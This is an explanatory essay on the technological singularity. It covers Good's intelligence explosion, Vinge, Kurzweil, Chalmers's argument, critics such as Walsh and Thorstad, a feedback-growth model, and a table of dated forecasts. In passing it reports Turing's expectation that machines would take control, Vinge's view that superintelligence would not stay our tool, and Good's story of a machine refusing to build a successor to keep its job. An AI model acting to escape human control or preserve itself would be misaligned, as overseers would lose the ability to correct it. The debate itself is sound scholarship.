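# Singularity predictions and the case against the singularity as the central story of AI and robotics

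## What is the singularity, and where did the idea come from?

The technological singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. The best-known argument for it is that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine better than people at that work could design a better machine. That machine could design a better one still, and human engineers would soon have no part in the process. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers, roboticists and philosophers have contributed to the idea since the 1950s, and they disagree about which part of it is essential.

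Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. Researchers have no agreed test for it. A superintelligence far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. Writers also use the phrase loosely, for anything from AI tools that help human researchers to a laboratory with no people in it. In the simplest version of the singularity, AGI leads to recursive self-improvement, which leads to superintelligence. Several of the idea's founders allowed for other routes, some of which don't require AGI.

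### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea that history is accelerating towards a limit is older than the computer. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a collection of essays for and against the idea, traces it through nineteenth-century philosophy to two writers who put technology at the centre. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people reject all advanced machinery because they fear that machines will evolve to surpass them. The American historian Henry Adams proposed in 1904 to measure technological progress by the coal a society burns, and in 1909 he drew history as a curve with a vertical asymptote, a date that the curve approaches while rising without limit.

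The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The wording comes from Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later authors often print it as von Neumann's own, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the term.

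Both were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis for a point near which a function has no limit, not even an infinite one. In any neighbourhood of the point, the function's values come arbitrarily close to every complex number. Applied to history, the term suggests that the rule for extending the curve breaks down, not merely that the curve gets very steep. Ulam's sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines.

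In 1951 Alan Turing argued that once machines could think, they would soon surpass people, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, then proposed a mechanism, and Muehlhauser traces a first version of it to 1959.

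Good (1962) gave an early version of the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, one could probably then build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", by which he meant far faster than any science ever had before. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, specially bred human geniuses might still bring about the explosion, and might then find a way through the ceiling. Good thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling.

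The most quoted version of the idea is Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

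Good made several other points that writers usually omit when they quote him. He discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job, and answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Self-improvement could therefore involve either a series of machines or a single machine that grows. He also responded to the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence when it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but said that an ultraintelligent one could be built for perhaps twice the cost. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and valued the machine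 at a million times that, a "megakeynes", though he admitted he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. Until someone built such a machine, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working very closely together, with machines providing speed and accuracy in routine calculation and people providing imagination.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power to machines of human ability, and then to robots that would improve themselves, surpass people and spread into space. The title reflects his view of these robots as humanity's offspring and heirs, whereas Good had asked what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth to the world. Moravec thought people might join the robots by transferring their own minds into machines.

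It was the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge who joined the machine argument to the word. In an essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would create intelligence greater than the human kind within about thirty years, and he listed four ways in which it might do so:

- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent;
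- large computer networks that do the same, together with the people who use them;
- links between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human mind.

All but the last of these routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on the steady hardware improvement that Moravec had charted. He called the interface and network routes intelligence amplification, meaning the use of computers to extend what people can do rather than to build machines that work without them. He thought this was very likely the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans.

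Vinge used an analogy from evolution to explain why greater intelligence would lead to runaway progress. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each solution has to be tried out in the world. People can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests at much higher speed would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and they could create even more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge thought this was why our models fail at this point. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that only runs faster, from "strong" superhumanity, which differs in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight, and we may be as badly placed to imagine strong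 superhumanity as the dog is to imagine us.

Vinge believed von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of new technology. He thought Good had foreseen runaway growth in machine intelligence but not its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

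The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous by extrapolating trends in technology. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he developed his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so that technical change grows exponentially, by a constant factor in each equal period of time. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Twenty such doublings take forty years and multiply the starting number by about a million. LessWrong, an online forum with its own reference wiki, lists internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans as similar trends. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil projected such trends forward and predicted that the singularity would arrive in about 2045.

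Eden and colleagues set out the reasoning that Kurzweil shares with Moravec in four steps: the history of technology shows that progress has long been accelerating; there are good reasons to expect the acceleration to last for at least several more decades; if it does, the results will transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies; so the transformation is likely. This is an induction from past trends, and none of its steps involves a machine that designs machines. An exponential curve, unlike Adams's, has no vertical asymptote. It is finite at every date and looks the same at every point if one rescales the axis. Anything singular about Kurzweil's singularity must therefore come from what people and machines can do once the curve reaches a certain height.

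### One word, several claims

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" covered at least three lines of thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorted them into schools in a post for the institute's blog. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a "strong" claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocate |
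|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far; minds better than ours will make a future that differs from the present in kind. | To know what a superhuman mind would do one would have to be at least as intelligent, so the future after its arrival is wholly unpredictable. | Vinge |
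| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence makes technology; once technology improves intelligence, the loop closes and feeds itself. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits. | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which holds that no one can predict what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, which holds that progress after that arrival would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and so outpace Moore's law. These two claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, because saying that intelligence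 will climb until it reaches physical limits is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter minds arrive.

Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three schools together. With some irritation, he added a fourth meaning, which he heard from people who knew of none of the three, that a group of nerds believes something huge and unspecified is about to happen. He also credited Vinge with coining the word. That is fair for the sense that involves superhuman minds, though Vinge's own essay quotes Ulam's sentence from thirty-five years earlier.

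Philosophers and AI theorists have mostly used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010) that people now often use the term this way. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats the two as the same process, in which machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter, then find further improvements they could not have found before. Some have preferred to drop the word. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) began their defense of the likelihood of an intelligence explosion by listing what they were not claiming, because the public associates "singularity" with several ideas they did not want to defend.

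The computer scientist Amnon Eden spent years collecting arguments on both sides, and concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every careful account of the singularity combines three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is growth at a rising pace in some quantity. The quantity varies widely between accounts, and candidates include computations per second per dollar, economic output, intelligence itself, and the spacing of milestones in evolution. Superintelligence is a level of ability at which the usual measures become meaningless, since an IQ score ranks a person against other people and cannot rank a mind orders of magnitude beyond all of them.

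Discontinuity is the turning point, and Eden thinks the main metaphor for it comes more from physics than from mathematics. In theory, quantities such as density become infinite at the centre of a black hole and so lose their meaning. The event horizon is the boundary around that centre. Not even light can escape from inside it, so nobody outside can observe what happens within. Writers on the singularity use the horizon as a metaphor for the limit of human foresight and for a point of no return. The turning point need not be sudden. Some authors expect it to take a few hours and others several decades.

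Eden's three elements help distinguish uses of the word. Ulam's sentence includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence, as Vinge noticed. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" but described the transition as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. His use of the word keeps the acceleration but drops much of the discontinuity.

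The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts two of the three elements of the singularity, accelerating change and superintelligence, but rejects the third. He compares galaxies, living things and machines such as aeroplanes by energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per unit of time for each unit of its mass. He finds that complexity has been rising at an accelerating pace throughout cosmic history, and he expects superintelligence to be the next leap beyond sentient beings. But the universe has produced more intricate systems from simpler ones many times before, and he sees no reason to rank the next such step above the earlier ones.

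The term is also ambiguous about who or what becomes superintelligent. Eden distinguishes a singularity of artificial minds from one of enhanced people, who would become superintelligent by merging with their technology. Writers usually present the first as a danger to human existence and the second as an escape from disease and ageing, and Eden blames much of the confusion in the press on using one word for such different outcomes. Vinge's essay draws a less clear contrast. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove the safer path, but reported that he could not show it. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite, and Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one that carries our evolutionary past.

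### The prediction and the story

All of these are versions of a hypothesis. Each claims that something will happen and gives reasons, and evidence can count for or against it. When Eden and colleagues invited contributions to their volume, they asked what the singularity hypothesis claims and what could refute it. The singularity narrative, by contrast, is the use of the singularity as the main story about what AI research is for and where it is heading. One judges a narrative by its effects, such as the problems students choose, the projects that get money and the questions the public thinks to ask.

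From the start, the prediction of an intelligence explosion has been accompanied by claims about what people should build. Good opened his 1965 paper by asserting that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and introduced the intelligence explosion only a section later. But a person can accept the prediction without accepting that research goal. Vinge firmly believed the prediction, yet thought the usual view of the research was too narrow. He observed that people who speak of superhuman intelligence usually imagine an AI project, while work on networks and interfaces seems mundane to them. He wanted that work to receive the same recognition, without any cut in AI funding, and proposed chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, tools that combine an artist's judgement with a machine's graphics, and decision aids in which the user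 also guides the program.

Critics of the singularity may target the hypothesis, the narrative or both. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, attacks the hypothesis by arguing that technological progress always levels off after a period of apparent acceleration. If he is right, the second step of the argument from trends fails. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, challenges the narrative by proposing that the field aim instead for "multiplicity", in which diverse groups of people and machines work together. Those who mock the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds" tend to attack both, denying that the transformation is coming and attributing the story's appeal to mysticism, science fiction or greed.

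Eden complains that some critics refute the plot of *The Terminator*, in which a malevolent computer sends robots to hunt people down, and think they have answered Good or Vinge. He calls this popular version the singularity "meme" and notes that most of the serious authors explicitly reject the robot uprising. Those who write about the risks of artificial superintelligence worry about a machine that could do harm through indifference to people rather than hatred.

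## Would a machine that can design better machines set off an explosion?

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design even better ones. That argument supports only a single step, from the machine that people built to a better one. An explosion needs many steps in succession, each reasonably large, within a fairly short time. Most of the debate since 1965 has been about whether the later steps would happen.

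Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that critics would have to say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
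2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is more cautious than most writers on the singularity are. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion trivial.

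For the step to human-level AI, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that a simulation that behaves as people do would count as AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom object to this second argument that intelligence may have evolved on very few planets. Anyone who wonders about it must live on one of them, so our own existence tells us little about how hard the process is. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Philosophers such as John Searle object that a simulated brain might not understand anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because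 a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

He argues that engineers will probably be able to get from AI to AI+ by extending whatever method gave them human-level AI. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and they can give a learning system a better algorithm or more training. Some methods can't be extended this way. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent either, so emulation would have to be combined with another method to exceed the human level.

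The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ is a longer version of Good's. The first machine more intelligent than any person would be better at design than the people who built it, so it could build a successor that beats it by at least the margin by which it beats them. The successor could do the same, and so on by mathematical induction. If the margin is 10 per cent, 49 generations are enough to multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for some kind of machine that we can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

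This induction puts no limit on how long each generation takes. If each of the 49 generations took two years, the process would last 98 years. Chalmers therefore considers adding a "speed explosion", in which each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer and also works twice as fast. Generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and an infinite number of them fit into four years. He does not think physics allows the infinite version, but he thinks the combined gains in intelligence and speed could push machines far beyond human ability in a relatively short time.

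Several prominent critics accept much of this. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people within a few decades and denied only that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputed the growth in intelligence that a singularity would then require.

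### Is there a single scale to climb?

All of Chalmers's premises rank systems by how intelligent they are, and some critics think no such ranking exists. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has made much the same objection.

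The AI researcher François Chollet offers a different reason for caution. In a 2019 definition that Thorstad cites, Chollet describes intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with, the experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. On this definition, a machine can gain many skills from an enormous amount of training data without becoming more intelligent. A list of tasks at which machines have overtaken people would then be poor evidence that they are on the way to an explosion.

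However, people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, which many psychologists explain by a general factor, *g*. Chalmers notes that others regard *g* as a statistical artefact, and that abilities correlated in people need not be correlated in machines.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence mathematically, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a score between zero and one. Hutter (2012) explains in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the score is a system's expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. In principle, a dog, a person and a chess program could all be placed on this scale. But any system has an average, even one that does very well at half of its tasks and very badly at the rest. So the measure shows that a single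 ranking is possible, but not that the abilities being averaged rise together.

Their scale also has a maximum, which belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decision in every situation but that no real computer could run, because it needs unlimited computation. So intelligence in this sense cannot go to infinity. Hutter shows how easily a change of scale can create an infinity, using an imaginary world that contains only chess. Perfect play counts as intelligence 1, and the best program at each time *t* before 1 has intelligence *t*, so progress is steady and reaches perfection at time 1. If the same programs are scored by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the old score, the new score is infinite at time 1, even though the best program has only become slightly better at chess. Walsh makes the opposite point, that exponential growth in intelligence is a straight line on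 a logarithmic scale.

Chalmers accepts that his argument works only on scales that fit our ordinary sense of how far apart two minds are. He also gives a version that does not depend on the notion of intelligence. Suppose a system with more of some ability G, such as programming, is proportionately better at creating systems with G. Suppose also that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that large enough gains in G bring gains in some other ability H that we care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. Then, unless something prevents it, G will explode and so will H.

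This seems to me a good answer to Riemer and Peter, though it has a price.

A machine that fails at things any child can do could still set off an explosion in programming if it is good at designing programmers. Those failures would limit how far the explosion spread. Chalmers thinks it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with design ability than that the ability to be happy would, and he calls the extent of such correlations an open question.

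### Why would the human level matter?

Walsh asks why anything special should happen when machines reach human-level intelligence. Intelligence ranges from cockroach to mouse to human and also varies among people, so it is unclear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that we are less special than we thought, and Walsh expects AI to show the same. One could answer that people are the only creatures clever enough to design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes we are clever enough to build a machine that can start the process, which is the point to be proved.

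In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) answers each of Walsh's objections. Here he appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. That would put people in a special class of machine. But the thesis concerns what a system could compute with unlimited resources. It has no bearing on how well or how quickly the system thinks, since a universal computer can run a very stupid program.

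A simpler reply is that human researchers currently design AI, so the threshold that matters is their skill at AI research rather than human intelligence in general. A machine can help with that work before it reaches their level, and could take it over once it passes them. Chalmers points out that a machine well below the human level overall could in principle start the process if it had the right ability to improve itself.

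Walsh objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it, an argument he considers among his strongest. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech and images, but the improved systems had not improved deep learning; people had done that slowly, by thinking about it. People, too, find it much easier to learn a particular task than to learn how to learn. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, but he concedes that this is probably the best of Walsh's objections and that whether intelligence can be improved much further is speculation. His reply does not cover the earlier stages, when machines are not yet superintelligent. Walsh was also describing the field of 2016, and AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors. Researchers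 can measure how much they speed it up.

Speed alone may not get a machine across the threshold either. Walsh, borrowing an example from Vinge, observes that a dog that thought faster still would not play chess. Yampolskiy suggests that a dog might play a decent game after thousands of years of training, since brains are adaptable, though he admits that nobody can test this without an accurate digital dog. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites better replies from Bostrom, who argues that an artificial mind might think up to a million times faster than a human one, and Kaj Sotala, who argues that more powerful mental representations could also let it think better than people. The dog is the wrong comparison for Chalmers's argument anyway, because that argument starts from machines that can already do what human designers do. A human-level designer that thinks a thousand times faster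 gets through a great deal of design work, provided nothing else slows it down.

### Do the gains shrink?

Chalmers suggests that denying the proportionality thesis may be the most promising way to resist his argument. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might allow a machine to design a successor only 5 per cent better, which designs one 2.5 per cent better, and so on. Even if the series continues forever, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Walsh gives a similar example in which each improvement is half the size of the last and the total never more than doubles.

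The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought the argument was invalid because ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as at least δ better than the last, so the improvements in his proof cannot shrink below δ. He is right about the logic, but that leaves the question of whether real machines would keep improving by that much.

Yampolskiy points out that diminishing returns do not necessarily limit growth. The harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, has shrinking terms, yet its sum eventually passes any number. But the sum needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. If each term were the gain from one generation of machines, intelligence would grow without limit, but too slowly for an explosion.

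To support the claim that the gains would continue, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability seems fairly small, but it led to a large difference in what each could design: "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. No critic denies that returns can be high at the start. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that the machines he designed could design anything.

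Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad also cites a 2020 study of Moore's law by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept pace with Moore's law only by adding more people and money.

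Thorstad allows that artificial researchers would cope better with one cause of the decline, the amount that a researcher now has to know. But he thinks another cause, that the easier ideas have already been found, is a fact about the problem and would affect any researcher. This is convincing as far as it goes, but it leaves out that in a feedback process the researchers, human or machine, also get better with each discovery. The outcome depends on whether they improve faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

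He also has an argument about how much better they would get. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rises this slowly with its inputs, exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

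This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Each 400-point gain in a chess or Go player's Elo rating multiplies the expected odds of winning by about ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad asks anyone who dislikes his measures to supply another that shows consistent exponential growth. That is a fair challenge, but such a measure would not settle the matter either. An explosion depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up AI research, which neither Elo ratings nor weather forecasts measure.

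### Experiments, chips and physical limits

Steps that a machine cannot speed up may limit how quickly it can improve itself. If a machine can speed up nine-tenths of the work in a process without limit, but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and applies it to self-improvement, where the slow part might be mining materials, building a chip factory or generating power.

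In Chalmers's speed explosion, the first generation takes 24 months. If 2.4 of those months go on manufacturing that no amount of intelligence can speed up, no later generation can take less than 2.4 months, and the 49 generations take about thirteen years instead of under four. That is still much less than the 98 years they would take at 24 months each. A bottleneck rules out unlimited acceleration, but how much acceleration remains possible depends on the bottleneck's size.

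Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that experiments are the slow part of making progress. In his model, an agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis to test. Otherwise it picks at random. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent that picks the best one 90 per cent of the time tests a productive one 91 per cent of the time. An agent that picks the best one 10 per cent of the time tests a productive one 19 per cent of the time, so the first agent progresses nearly five times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches but can't exceed nine, the ratio of the two intelligence levels. Each test also takes the same time whichever agent runs it. In simulations where a test took 100 units of time, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis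 needed 902 units to make every available gain. It needed 9.4 units when a test took one unit, as it might in a purely digital field.

Much of this follows from how Luuk sets up the model. It counts skill at picking hypotheses as intelligence, but not a scientist's ability to find a quicker test, learn more from each result or run a hundred tests at once. The floor set by slow experiments is more robust than the cap on the speed-up, and it matters most for drugs, materials and machinery. Luuk treats digital work as the main exception. AI research is largely digital, but its experiments need large numbers of chips, which have to be manufactured.

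Physics also sets limits. Thorstad writes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms wide, that they need more power than engineers can safely push through a small area, and that a new factory costs billions of dollars. Walsh adds that some mathematical problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, and that the difficulty of others grows too fast for any exponential improvement in computers to match. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would not need to solve such problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Walsh partly concedes this, saying that AI mostly relies on rules of thumb that work well in practice.

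Walsh sees little reason to assume that the limits on intelligence are far above the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop just short of the maximum. Hutter can't rule out that people are near the top, but he knows of no good argument that they are. Chalmers and Hutter have the better case, because there is no reason for intelligence to peak at the human level comparable to the obvious reason why Moore's law must end.

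Chalmers expects that if anything stops an explosion, it will most likely be a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might be disinclined to create successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

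### A simple model of the feedback

A single equation shows what is at stake in the dispute over shrinking gains. Let *A* stand for AI capability, on some scale that people have agreed to use, and suppose it grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+*p*)

The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and *p* is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *cA*^*p*. As AI improves, this rate rises if *p* is above zero, stays the same if *p* is zero, and falls if *p* is below zero. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−*p*) times as long as the one before. The table gives three cases, each with a first doubling of 12 months.

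| | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 70 months | 120 months | 242 months |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 93 months | no finite time | no finite time |

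The 93 months is the sum of the geometric series 12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + …, which is 12/(1 − 0.87) with the ratio taken to more decimal places. In the other two cases the sum grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date.

The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. Their second doublings differ by less than four months, which a noisy measure of capability could easily hide. By the tenth doubling, the slowest case takes twelve times as long as the fastest. With negative feedback, proportional growth slows but never stops, and capability still rises a thousandfold in about twenty years. If a thousandfold gain amounts to superintelligence, that would satisfy Chalmers's "within decades" without an explosion. Thorstad argues against a stronger claim, that growth would accelerate for a long period, so his objections could succeed and still leave a slower version of Chalmers's conclusion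 intact.

The model reaches infinity at 93 months because it keeps *p* at 0.2 however large *A* becomes. By the 101st doubling, capability in the model doubles in about 30 seconds, which is too little time to test a new design, let alone make a chip. Some bottleneck would have lowered *p* long before that, so the assumption of constant feedback must have failed by month 93. In a well-known precedent from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and it reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations now expects population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

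Walsh notes that many believers in the singularity predict only exponential growth (*p* = 0). Bostrom goes further in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he treats the rate of improvement as "optimization power", or skilled design effort, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. He assumes that effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence while recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. That makes *p* equal to 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. On his figures, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18. He infers the falling recalcitrance from Moore's law, assuming that the effort behind it was roughly constant. Thorstad's reply damages this argument because Bloom and colleagues found that the effort had increased eighteenfold.

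Bostrom's fraction helps explain what *p* means in the economics of research. Each doubling of capability changes both the effective research effort available and the effort needed for the next doubling. If the available effort grows by the larger factor, each doubling takes less time than the last and *p* is positive, while if the needed effort does, each takes more time and *p* is negative. Falling research productivity is therefore not enough to show that *p* is negative, because it reflects only the growth in needed effort.

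The chip industry gives a rough idea of the numbers involved. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took around 15 per cent more effort than the last. If the chips had done the research themselves, and every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort, *p* would have been about 0.8 and progress would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find. With only a 10 per cent increase in effort per doubling, *p* would have been about −0.06 and progress would have slowed. Thorstad's evidence about computing power and performance matters here because it suggests that more transistors may add rather little to a machine's ability as a researcher. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work and wait for the same equipment, which lowers *p* further.

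Chalmers's argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. But the premise that takes AI+ to AI++ depends on an empirical number that may change as machines improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026), a note for the AI evaluation group METR, discusses a model of whether the feedback could sustain itself. A single good estimate of *p* would cover only the range of capability where it was measured, but an explosion requires *p* to stay above zero through every doubling from there to superintelligence.

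## How have the dated predictions turned out?

Chalmers allowed centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each step after it, so nobody now alive is likely to see his forecast proved wrong. Other writers named specific years, some of which have passed. The table lists the best-known forecasts and their outcomes as of late 2026. Two of them involve the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

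| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | A computer fools 30 per cent of judges in the Turing test | 2000 | Missed |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine ("more probable than not") | 2000 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Researchers substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation" | about 1997 | Missed |
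| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers reach human-level intelligence | 2010 | Right about the hardware, wrong about the intelligence |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence appears | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Hans Moravec, 1998 | AI reaches the human level | 2040 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

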